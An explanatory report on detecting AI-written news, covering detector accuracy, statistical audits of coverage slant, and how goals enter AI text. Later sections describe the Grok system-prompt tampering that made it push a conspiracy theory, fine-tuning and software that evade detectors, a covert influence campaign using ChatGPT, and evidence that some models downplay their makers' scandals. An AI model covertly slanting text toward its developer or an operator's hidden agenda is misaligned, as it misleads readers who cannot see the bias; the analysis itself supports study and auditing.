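### The misses nobody counts

Some editors and frequent chatbot users say they can always tell when a machine wrote something. Their experience can't confirm this, because nobody tells them about the AI texts they took for human ones.

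Suppose an editor receives 100 AI-written columns in a year, and 60 of them have stylistic signs of machine writing. The editor asks about those 60, and every author confesses. This looks like a perfect record to the editor, who published the other 40 and remembers them as good human writing. If better models reduce the number of columns with signs to 20, the editor will catch fewer AI columns and may conclude that contributors have stopped using chatbots.

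False accusations are also hard to count, because an innocent author's denial of using AI looks much like a guilty author's, and an editor who is sure of the signs of machine writing will believe neither.

Blind tests avoid the problem because the researchers know who wrote each text, but they can measure only how well people recognise the texts in the test. Russell and colleagues mostly used articles that a model had written from a short prompt, and Hanania published the first version each chatbot gave him. A columnist who supplies notes and old columns, asks for five drafts and rewrites the best one would produce text that is harder to recognise. Nobody knows how much published AI text is made this way.

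Counts made with detectors have the same gap. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), which ran Pangram on campaign material, therefore describes its results as a measure of detectable AI text, not of AI use overall. The newspaper audit's 9% figure is best read the same way.

### What detectors learn

Readers who can't recognise machine writing can now use software to detect it. Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers scan posts with the detector Pangram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). The feature has angered some writers, one of whom called it "guilty until proven human". Pangram correctly identified all six of Hanania's texts.

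Developers usually build a detector by training a program on many human-written and AI-written texts to give the AI-written ones higher scores. The user then needs a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones. A publisher that fears accusing an honest writer should set it high, while one that mainly wants to keep out AI spam can set it lower.

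Such a program mostly learns the style of post-trained chatbots. Pangram classified most of the text from base models, which have no post-training, as human. A detector therefore relies on the same chatbot habits that a practised reader notices, though it can weigh many more of them at once. If companies changed those habits, both detectors and readers would have to learn the new ones.

The best detectors work well on text from commonly used chatbots. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, and on AI versions of those passages by GPT-4.1, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On passages of medium length or longer, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It was the only one of the four that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing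 much AI text. RoBERTa, a free program, did so badly that Jabarian and Imas advise against using it when the stakes are high.

Later tests of Pangram mostly confirm its low rate of false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran version 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when there should have been almost no AI text, and the program flagged two of them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites an evaluation of version 3.3, released in May 2026, on texts kept out of the training data. The program wrongly flagged 0.04% of the human texts and missed 0.14% of the AI texts.

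Misses are more common outside such evaluations. Version 4 missed 29% of machine text in languages other than English. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from websites that reporters had identified as publishers of AI text. If a machine wrote all of them, which the study assumes but could not check, each program missed about 30%. The two programs disagreed about 19 articles. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* notes that Pangram works best on text that is written in full sentences, is over 100 words long, and is of a kind common online, so it is poorly suited to headlines, captions and news in brief.

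### Mixed text and disputed flags

Detectors are less useful when a person and a model both worked on a text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Half were from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and half from 2023 to 2025. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash either rewrite each abstract to improve the prose or write a new one from the full article.

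| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Older originals, rewritten by Gemini | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Newer originals, rewritten by Gemini | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts by Gemini, both periods | about 97% | about 85% |

Karr and colleagues object that a flag doesn't show whether an author had AI polish a text or write it. If Gemini replaced most of the words in the rewritten abstracts, they are AI-written in the sense used here, and Pangram is right to flag them. But the claims and findings still belong to the scientists, so a flag would be poor evidence that the scientists had cheated. Newspapers have the same difficulty with contributors such as Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth.

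The recent originals are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of their authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of those in chemistry and 26.6% of those in theology. It flagged none of the older abstracts in any field, so a tendency to mistake theologians' prose for a machine's can't by itself explain the theology figure. The most likely explanation is that many recent authors used AI. But some people may also have started to write more like chatbots, and a test on abstracts from 2013 can't show how a detector treats that kind of writing. The older sample is also fairly small. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written abstracts, a sample of 306 would still contain no false positives about one time in twenty.

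In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize, a major award for African short stories, and Pangram flagged almost all of his story as AI-generated. Kundizeza says it is entirely his own work. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports the company's claim that its tool wrongly flags only one text in 24,000. Even if that average is correct, it doesn't settle the case, because the tool wrongly flags some writers more often than others. Version 3.3, for example, reduced false positives for non-native writers of English, so earlier versions had wrongly flagged those writers more often. Drafts and a revision history would be better evidence than another scan.

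Detectors also change how people write. The Week quotes Alex Kirshner, a writer for Slate, who runs articles through the detector Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. If many journalists do the same, human writing will become easier to tell apart from chatbots' writing, but the journalists will have discarded good sentences.

### How often a flag is right

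A low false positive rate doesn't tell an editor how far to trust a particular flag. For that, the editor needs the share of flagged articles that are really AI-written. This depends on how common AI-written articles are in the first place. If b is the share of articles that are AI-written, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

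The table applies a hypothetical detector to two sets of 100,000 articles. Its false positive rate is 0.08%, close to the 0.1% that Pangram showed on opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. The table also assumes that the detector catches 95% of AI-written articles, since nobody knows the catch rate for real newspaper articles. In one set, 9% of the articles are AI-written, about the share that the newspaper audit flagged overall. In the other, 0.7% are AI-written, the share for news in the three national papers.

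| | 9% AI-written | 0.7% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles | 9,000 | 700 |
| AI-written articles flagged | 8,550 | 665 |
| Human-written articles | 91,000 | 99,300 |
| Human-written articles flagged | 73 | 79 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 89% |

The number of false positives barely changes, but they make up a much larger share of the flags in the second set. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of AI writing in a paper that seldom uses AI than in a typical local paper. About one in nine flagged reports in the national papers would have been written by a journalist without AI.

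The assumed catch rate has little effect on the share of flags that are right. If the detector caught only 70% of AI-written articles, 99% of flags would still be right in the first set and 86% in the second. The false positive rate has a much larger effect. If it were 1%, which the older abstracts can't quite rule out, 90% of flags would be right in the first set and only 40% in the second. A newspaper that plans to question its reporters over flags should first test the detector on its own articles from before 2022.

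### Models trained on one author

The best evidence that the signs of machine writing can be removed comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public.

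When the models were given only instructions, the trained readers favoured the human passages by odds of about six to one on style and nearly eight to one on quality. The general readers saw no difference in style and preferred the AI passages on quality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further, or fine-tuned it, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. This reversed the trained readers' verdict. By the study's estimates, they would now choose the AI passage 74% of the time on style and 58% on quality, and general readers would choose it 80% and 70% of the time. Pangram had flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone, but it flagged 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged none of the fine-tuned models' passages.

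Among passages written from instructions alone, the higher Pangram scored a passage as likely machine writing, the less the trained readers liked it, partly because of its clichés. General readers showed no such dislike. This counts against the first premise, which depends on ordinary readers noticing the stylistic signs and treating them as a warning.

The human writers in the study were imitating someone else, so it doesn't show that the models write better than Han Kang. The passages were short, and an article needs facts, which fine-tuning on old work doesn't supply. Pangram has released new versions since the study, and the 2026 tests described above did not include models fine-tuned on one author. Developers can train models to evade a detector, and independent tests have given conflicting results on how well Pangram detects AI text that has been altered by software sold to disguise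 it.

Still, the method seems within reach of a newspaper or a public relations firm. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Within the range studied, models trained on larger bodies of work did not imitate their authors any better, so a long-serving columnist's archive might be enough. The second premise is therefore plausible for news, though the study didn't test it there. Most AI-written news that researchers have found still carries the usual signs, but they would also find this if better imitations were passing unnoticed.

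### How AI copy has come to light

In many of the known newsroom cases, something other than style exposed the AI copy. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of these cases, *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. The Mississippi Free Press noticed nothing odd about one columnist until an invoice arrived under a different name. The column was AI-written and its author was fake. A mismatched invoice also exposed Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelancer who had written for Wired. According to the technology site Techdirt, Blanchard had pitched a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators supposedly trained in secret. Neither the town nor Blanchard appears to exist. At least six publications carried articles under Blanchard's name, and each article made the next pitch look more credible.

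Other cases were exposed when someone checked a source. The Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer supplement with an article on food trends that quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist. According to PEN America, a free-expression organisation, the university's staff directory listed no such person, and reporters could not verify the sources in an article about hammocks either.

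Another risk of invented quotations is that the people quoted may read them. In the Netherlands, the freelancer Menno van den Bos suspected that an article about a Columbia Journalism Review issue contained AI-generated errors and contacted the review. One of the people misquoted wrote *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), which the review published. The journalist responsible, a senior figure at the publisher Mediahuis, apologised. The technology site Ars Technica also admitted publishing fabricated quotations, which its editor called a serious failure of its standards in a statement reproduced in What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI*. The New York Times presented an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as his own words.

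Sometimes the chatbot's own remarks reach print. In 2025 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published an article with a chatbot's offer to write an "even snappier" version in a "front-page style" left in the middle. The website First Word observes that nobody at the paper could have read the piece before it went to press. Some writers also admit to using AI, as one academic did before the Sydney Morning Herald removed the academic's article.

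Better prose would not have prevented any of these discoveries, except perhaps the confessions. Checking a name, a quotation or an invoice works just as well on a perfectly written article, and it catches human fabricators too. But these checks find carelessness and fraud, and the list can contain only people who made a mistake. If the quarry company had paid a real resident to sign a column, and the facts and invoice were correct, the column would pass every check.

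## What statistics can reveal when each article looks clean

Suppose the quarry company pays residents to sign fifty columns in one year for a newspaper that also runs hundreds of ordinary reports on the dispute. Each column may look clean, but the coverage as a whole now leans towards the quarry, and an auditor can measure that lean by counting. The smallest lean the auditor can detect depends on the number of articles and on what the auditor compares them with.

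### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, or TV, is a number from 0 to 1 for how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution describes a kind of article, such as those journalists write or those a model writes. Take any yes-or-no question about an article, such as whether it mentions the wells, and compare how often the answer is yes for each kind. TV is the largest gap that any such question can produce. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* also gives an equivalent formula:

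TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summing over all possible articles x

To take a tiny invented case, suppose articles about the quarry differ only in their opening.

| Article opens with | Journalists | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| The wells | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| The date of the vote | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, and half of that is 10 points, so TV is 0.1. The share of articles that open with jobs differs by exactly this much between the model and the journalist. If a reader sees one article that is equally likely to come from either, the best strategy is to guess "model" if it opens with jobs and "journalist" otherwise. That guess is right 55% of the time. In general, the best strategy is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, which is 50% when TV is 0 and 100% when TV is 1.

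### The limit on detectors and the reply

Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can exceed a limit set by TV:

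AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Whether a detector flags a text is a yes-or-no question, so at any threshold the share of AI texts flagged can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold changes, and the formula gives the area under the highest curve this limit allows. A TV of 0.1 allows an AUROC of at most 0.595. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of about 0.55 or more. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

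Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to shrink as models improve. They compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with the web text it imitates, and the larger versions' text was closer. Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Merging words hides differences, so the true distances are at least as large as the measured ones.

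GPT-2 also had none of the post-training that gives today's chatbots their style. The best detectors' near-perfect results on ordinary chatbot text imply that TV is close to 1 for that text. The limit matters more for models trained to imitate one author, whose passages Pangram mostly missed. Those misses don't prove that TV is small, because a better detector might succeed. Garland (2026) makes the same point in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* about any classifier that fails to tell two kinds of writing apart.

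Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit looks so severe only because it applies to a single text. Someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between a set of machine posts and a set of human posts rises towards 1 as the sets grow, unless the two kinds of writing are identical. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is measured between single texts, so halving the TV quadruples the number of texts needed.

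The best guess about whether a journalist or the model wrote a single quarry article was right 55% of the time. Given 100 articles that all come from journalists or all from the model, guessing "model" when at least 45 open with jobs, and "journalists" otherwise, is right about 84% of the time.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple program's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged pairs of texts instead of single ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, combining two independent texts should raise it to only about 81%, so part of the gain probably came from retraining the program on pairs. The theory still predicts an improvement from judging texts together. Texts that depend on one another, such as paragraphs on the same topic, each add less information, so by the same theory detection requires more of them.

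### Why influence cannot hide from every test

The rule that limits detectors also limits influence. Replace the detector's score with a reader's response r(x), scored from 0 to 1. It might be the proportion of readers who would vote for the quarry after reading article x. If those readers switch from articles of kind P to articles of kind Q, then

|average response to Q − average response to P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

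The inequality follows from writing the change in the average as Σ r(x) × (Q(x) − P(x)). Articles that have become more common add at most their increase, because r is never above 1, and those that have become rarer cannot raise the average, because r is never below 0. The increases sum to TV, so the average can rise by at most TV, and the same reasoning limits a fall. Garland applies the inequality to detectors, but it holds for any score between 0 and 1, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes in its chapter on comparing distributions.

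Suppose 60% of readers support the quarry after an article that opens with jobs, 40% after one that opens with the wells, and 50% after one that opens with the date. Average support is then 50% among readers of the journalists' articles and 52% among readers of the model's. This two-point shift is well below the ten-point limit. The shift would reach ten points only if every reader supported the quarry after an article that opens with jobs and opposed it after one that opens with the wells.

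Slanted coverage can change readers' opinions only if it differs from the coverage they would otherwise have had, and a good enough test can find that difference. If no test could find it, however many articles the tester collected, the slant would have no effect on readers on average. Influence can therefore go undetected only when observers lack enough articles or a good enough test. This is little reassurance, because readers, editors and auditors all have such limits.

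The argument also distinguishes style from slant. A company can train a model to drop its em dashes and neat endings, which makes its articles more like a journalist's. But if the articles still leave out the wells, an auditor can find that difference. If the model matched a newspaper's journalists in every respect, including what they choose to report, its articles would have only the journalists' slants.

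A large total variation distance (TV) doesn't imply that the articles influence readers much. A model that began every article with the same odd word would be easy to detect but might not change anyone's mind. Experiments are needed to measure how much real articles influence readers.

### How many articles an audit needs

Suppose a neutral outlet would frame the dispute in the quarry's favour in 50% of its articles, and a suspect outlet does so in 55%. An auditor reads a sample and marks each article as favourable or not. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing a neutral outlet and wants an 80% chance of catching this one. If d is the tilt as a fraction, here 0.05, the number of articles required is

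N ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.55 / d²

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance, while 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. The answer is about 620 articles. In a sample of that size, a neutral outlet would average 310 favourable articles and exceed 330 only one time in twenty, while the tilted outlet would average 341.

That calculation assumes the auditor knows which slant to look for. If there are 1,000 slants to check, from the choice of quoted experts to the placing of the residents' objections, a 5% risk of a false alarm on each would produce about 50 false alarms at a neutral outlet. The auditor can keep the risk of any false alarm at about 5% by reducing the risk for each slant to 1 in 20,000. This would take about 2,200 articles, less than four times as many as checking a single slant.

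Small tilts are much harder to find. Even an auditor testing a single suspicion needs about 15,500 articles to detect a tilt from 50% to 51%, far more than a town's newspaper would publish about one quarry.

The same formula gives the largest tilt an outlet can hide. This tilt shrinks as 1/√N, so the number of extra favourable articles the outlet can hide grows only as √N.

| Articles audited | Tilt with an 80% chance of discovery | Extra favourable articles |
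|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 39 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 124 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 points | 1,240 |

An outlet that wants to be safe from detection must keep its tilt well below these figures. In 10,000 articles, an auditor would have about a one-in-three chance of finding even half the listed tilt. This partly answers the fifth premise of the worry, that small tilts add up when a few models write for many outlets. They do, but an auditor can also combine the outlets' articles into a larger sample and find a smaller tilt.

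A slant can be clear in an archive of articles even when its effect on readers is too small for most experiments to measure. In the invented example, support was 60% after a favourable article and 40% after an unfavourable one, so a five-point tilt in coverage would shift average opinion by one point (0.05 × 20). An auditor could find that tilt by reading 620 articles. To detect the shift in opinion with the same error rates, a researcher who gave two groups different coverage and then asked each person for a yes or no would need about 31,000 people per group, or 62,000 in total. Asking people before and after they read would reduce that number, but probably not to the size of a normal survey.

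### Measuring AI writing across a whole archive

Researchers already use large samples to estimate the share of an archive that is AI-written, which is a simpler thing to measure than slant. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that every text has the same source, so their setting doesn't fit a newspaper that mixes human and AI text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) handles such a mix in peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on one another's papers. Its method estimates the AI-written share without deciding who wrote any particular review.

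Liang and colleagues started with reviews from before ChatGPT and had a model write reviews from the same instructions. They then measured how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each set. If a share α of a new archive is AI-written, each adjective's frequency should be a fraction α of the way from its human frequency to its AI frequency. For example, if an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 2% of the new archive's sentences, its frequency is a tenth of the way from human to AI, which suggests that α is 10%. They combined the evidence from all adjectives by choosing the α that made the archive's sentences most probable.

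The researchers tested their method on archives that mixed human and AI text in known proportions, and their estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. They then estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held after its release. Reviews for the Nature group's journals showed no clear rise. Using a model only to correct typos and grammar barely changed the estimate. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, a pattern that would be hard to see in any one review.

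In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers applied the method to text that feeds the news. By September 2024, the AI share of text was about 24% in corporate press releases on the service Newswire and 14% in press releases by United Nations country teams. Growth had slowed since late 2023, either because most of the likely users had already adopted AI or because newer models' writing was harder to recognise. The method cannot separate these explanations. The detector company later found AI text in nearly half of the press releases it counted in June 2026. This suggests that any levelling-off was temporary, although a share of releases isn't directly comparable with a share of text.

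Another approach starts from a detector's flags and corrects for its errors. With c again as the detector's catch rate and f as its false positive rate,

AI-written share = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

With f at 0.1%, the formula corrects the newspaper audit's 9.1% to a true share of 9.5% if Pangram caught 95% of AI-written articles, and to nearly 13% if it caught only 70%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate correction of this kind that lets the false positive rate vary with language, length and type of website. It estimates that the AI share in August 2026 was 27.5% of pages on the web's least connected sites and 11.6% on its most connected.

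### The baseline problem

All these methods compare an archive with a baseline, the articles or rate that the auditor treats as normal. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, show how far off the results can be when the baseline doesn't fit. They built a baseline from scientific abstracts published in 2020 and versions rephrased by a model, then applied Liang and colleagues' estimator to abstracts from 2021. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the estimated AI share should have been about zero.

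The average estimate was 4.4%, but estimates varied by country, from close to zero for Russia to 9% for the United States. They also varied by field, from below 1% in mathematics and physics to 17% in economics and management. Economists evidently used some of the words that are common in AI writing before the models existed. When Wu and Yao gave every combination of country and field its own baseline, the average hardly changed, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 points to 1.6. An auditor of news would also need separate baselines for, say, business reports and match reports.

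A baseline can also go out of date, so Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the trends in word use from 2018 to 2022 to predict how scientists would have written without AI. They predicted that the word "these" would appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least about 25% of abstracts would have to be AI-assisted to explain the difference ((0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33)). By combining many such words across full papers, they estimate that 89% of papers had AI assistance somewhere in their text.

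That estimate depends on how people would write today without AI, which nobody can observe. Some people pick up words that chatbots overuse and others avoid them, and Holzwarth and colleagues can't tell which effect is larger. The estimate also depends on how researchers produce their samples of AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two earlier studies that estimated the AI share of the same computer science abstracts and got 35% and 18% because they had prompted models differently.

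Garland objects that there is no single human style to use as a baseline. Suppose one writer in ten has a style so close to a model's that the TV between them is 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of the model's texts must flag at least 75% of each such writer's texts, and so at least 7.5% of all human-written texts. These numbers are invented, and Pangram's low false positive rate on old opinion columns suggests that few columnists wrote that much like a model. But no improvement to a detector that sees only one text can protect the few who do.

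For slant, the baseline is partly a matter of opinion. The audit example rests on the assumption that favourable framing in 50% of articles is neutral. If hydrologists agree that the quarry would drain the wells, an even split already favours the company. The auditor could use the outlet's past coverage as the baseline instead, but the facts of the dispute may have changed since then. Rival outlets cover the same events, but they may be slanted too.

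Collecting more articles doesn't correct a wrong baseline. Suppose fair coverage would be favourable 52% of the time, but the auditor uses 50%. The auditor would wrongly accuse a fair outlet about a quarter of the time with 620 articles, and almost every time, with great confidence, with 15,500. Comparing coverage before and after a particular change, such as an outlet adopting a new model, avoids the argument over what is neutral, but shows only whether the coverage shifted.

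### What counting misses

Averages are of little use when an outcome depends on one article. If the newspaper alters one article in 10,000, TV is at most 0.0001, and the average response per article changes by no more than a hundredth of a point. But that article might be the front-page report that the whole town reads on the morning of the vote. The limit on influence still holds, but only for the average over the year's articles. With a sample of one, the auditor can't rely on statistics and must check the article's facts and find out who was behind it.

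Tailored text can defeat an audit even when there are plenty of articles. Suppose half the town's readers are parents and half are shopkeepers, and the newspaper has one article about school funding and one about trade. Each group supports the quarry at 60% after reading the article that suits it and at 40% after reading the other. If each reader gets one of the two at random, average support is 50%. If software sends each reader the article that suits them, support rises to 60%. The newspaper sends out equal numbers of the two articles in both cases, so an auditor who sees only the articles finds no difference. The auditor would also need to know who received which article. The limit on influence applies to these pairs of readers and articles, for which the TV between the two cases is 0.5, but few outsiders could get such records.

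When every outlet shares a slant, older articles may be the only baseline left for detecting it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) used this baseline to study wording. Juzek had a small version of GPT-4.1 complete half-sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021, then listed the 20 words in each language that the model most overused compared with the original writers. By 2023 and 2024, those words had become more common in the news in 26 of 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while the frequency of words that the model and people had used equally often fell by 4.5%.

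Verbs meaning "emphasise" were among the model's overused words in 24 of the languages, so unconnected outlets may be shifting toward the same vocabulary. Comparing the outlets only with each other in 2024 would miss any change they shared. Juzek's counts can't separate AI-written articles from those by journalists who have picked up the words, and using "emphasise" more often doesn't make coverage slanted. An auditor could look for a shared slant in the same way, by comparing today's coverage of an old subject with coverage from before 2022. A dispute that began after the outlets had all adopted the same model would have no earlier coverage to compare.

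## How someone's goals get into a news text

An audit can show that coverage is slanted without showing how the slant got there. The third premise of the worry is that AI-written news can serve goals that would make readers discount it if they knew about them. For this to happen unnoticed, accurate statements must be able to steer readers, since fact-checkers catch many false ones, and there must be a way for someone's goals to shape the text.

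### One hearing in two true reports

Suppose the town council holds a hearing on the quarry, which would employ 60 people. Of the 31 residents who speak, 22 oppose it, and several of those belong to a campaign group. The county's hydrologist explains that pumping could lower the water in 80 wells. The company's director offers to deepen any well that runs dry. Guards remove a man for shouting, and the council votes 4 to 3 to postpone its decision until November. A newspaper could print either of the following reports.

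> **Version 1.** The council on Tuesday delayed a quarry that would bring 60 jobs to the town. The director of the quarry company pointed out that it has offered to deepen any well that runs dry. "We want to be good neighbours for forty years," the director said. Activists raised concerns about water, and guards removed one man for shouting.

> **Version 2.** Most of the residents who spoke at Tuesday's hearing opposed a quarry that could lower the water in 80 wells. "In a dry summer, some kitchens would have no water," the county's hydrologist warned. The company claimed the quarry would create jobs. The council, split 4 to 3, put off its decision until November.

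| Choice | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A delay to new jobs | Opposition to a quarry |
| Order | Jobs first, water last | Water first, jobs later |
| Person quoted | The director | The hydrologist |
| Verbs | The director "pointed out", the council "delayed" | The company "claimed", the hydrologist "warned", the council "put off" |
| Labels | "Activists" | "Residents" |
| Effect with a number | 60 jobs | 80 wells |
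| Left out | The hydrologist's warning, the majority against, the close vote, the new date | The offer to deepen wells, the man's removal |

Each choice is defensible, because a report has to open with something and can't quote everyone. A reader of version 1 might notice the word "activists" but not that the report leaves out the hydrologist. With two options in each of the seven rows, a writer could produce up to 128 accurate reports of the same event. A model can write them all in minutes, and a client can then pick the most useful one.

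*Can AI Debias the News?*, a 2026 paper, suggests that loaded words matter less to readers' sense of bias than the framing of the argument. In its first study, a model made subtle word substitutions in left-leaning articles to make them more neutral. Conservative readers found the new versions no less biased and no more trustworthy, although a simulation with AI in place of the readers had shown a clear improvement. An editor who has a model check version 1 for loaded words might therefore correct the verbs without removing the slant.

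Some framing is noticeable only when someone compares many reports. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), which describes software for analysing media bias, lists "targeted" framing as a technique, in which the treatment changes depending on the politician or organisation involved. A newspaper does this if it always writes that companies "point out" things and that residents "claim" them.

Goals could reach such reports by at least five routes.

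| Route | Whose goals | In the quarry dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The publisher's or a client's | The newspaper's owner has the model open with jobs |
| The developer's training and hidden instructions | The AI company's | The AI company trains its model to speak well of an industry it invests in |
| Source material | Those of whoever supplied it | The model summarises the quarry company's press release |
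| Patterns in the training data | Nobody's | The model has read far more business news than geology |
| An aim acquired in training | The model's | The model favours whatever helps to build data centres, which need concrete |

### Instructions from a publisher or client

An owner who wants version 1 can get close to it without mentioning the quarry, by giving instructions to open with the economic effects, quote the person in charge of a project and stay under 60 words. Each instruction looks like ordinary house style, so a reporter who saw them might have no reason to object.

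Some models follow political instructions better than others. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise news articles under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-wing or right-wing. The summaries tended to cluster near the political centre, and xAI's Grok 4 expressed by far the most ideology. One evaluator scored all the summaries, so any tendency it had to rate texts as centrist would exaggerate the clustering. A pull towards the centre offers little protection in a local dispute, where an instruction such as "open with jobs" is neither left-wing nor right-wing.

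People running covert influence campaigns already use commercial chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in August 2026 that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune (2026) reported that the users hid their location and had ChatGPT write social media posts. The institute had published academic research under the wrong names. OpenAI considers it the core of a Russian influence operation.

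Those were social media posts, not newspaper articles. Outsiders rarely see the instructions that newspapers give their AI models, so nobody knows how often an owner uses those instructions to slant the news.

### The developer's training and hidden instructions

A developer can steer a chatbot through its system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation and that users usually can't see. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used for its chatbot Grok on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about South Africa, in reply to unrelated posts. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok's reply turned to the same subject, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

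xAI's explanation was that an unauthorised change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and xAI reversed it and promised more checks. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. Grok's system prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can read them.

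People noticed the change because Grok raised the subject in answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the answers would have looked relevant and the change might have lasted much longer. Its reach into newspapers would still have been limited, because a publisher that builds its own tool on a company's model usually writes its own system prompt. A slant from training would still affect the publisher's tool, because it is part of the model itself.

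There is now some evidence that AI models slant text in their developers' favour. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models from seven AI companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 ways of asking. It found that some companies' models downplay their makers' controversies more than others do. The comparison has to separate loyalty from general mildness, so a model counts as protecting its maker's reputation only if it is gentler than its rivals about that maker's scandals but not about other companies' scandals. According to the paper, ordinary conversations don't reveal the pattern, and finding it takes medium- to large-scale statistical tests.

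The tilt that post-training produces could influence readers without being detected. Suppose 60% of a model's accounts of its maker's scandals are mild, up from 50% before post-training. Each account could still look normal, and by the earlier formula an auditor would need about 155 accounts to have an 80% chance of finding the tilt.

*Corporate Loyalty* leaves open why only some companies' models behave this way. A company might have intended this, or its models might have learned it from training documents that describe the company favorably. News about AI companies is also a special case because developers have the most obvious interest in it.

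Evidence of intent is much weaker. One writer on AI risk reports that an employee of a major AI company mentioned having thought about making its models nudge users towards more favourable views of AI. In the writer's account, the employee had only thought about this and had not proposed it inside the company. This second-hand anecdote about an unnamed person shows at most that the idea has occurred to someone in the industry.

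### Press releases

A press release obviously serves the organisation that issues it, but readers lose sight of that organisation when a newspaper prints the release as news. By Pangram's count, nearly half of PR Newswire's releases contained AI text by June 2026. Aerts adds that about three-quarters of the flagged releases mixed human and AI text, and that about half of the typical flagged release was AI text.

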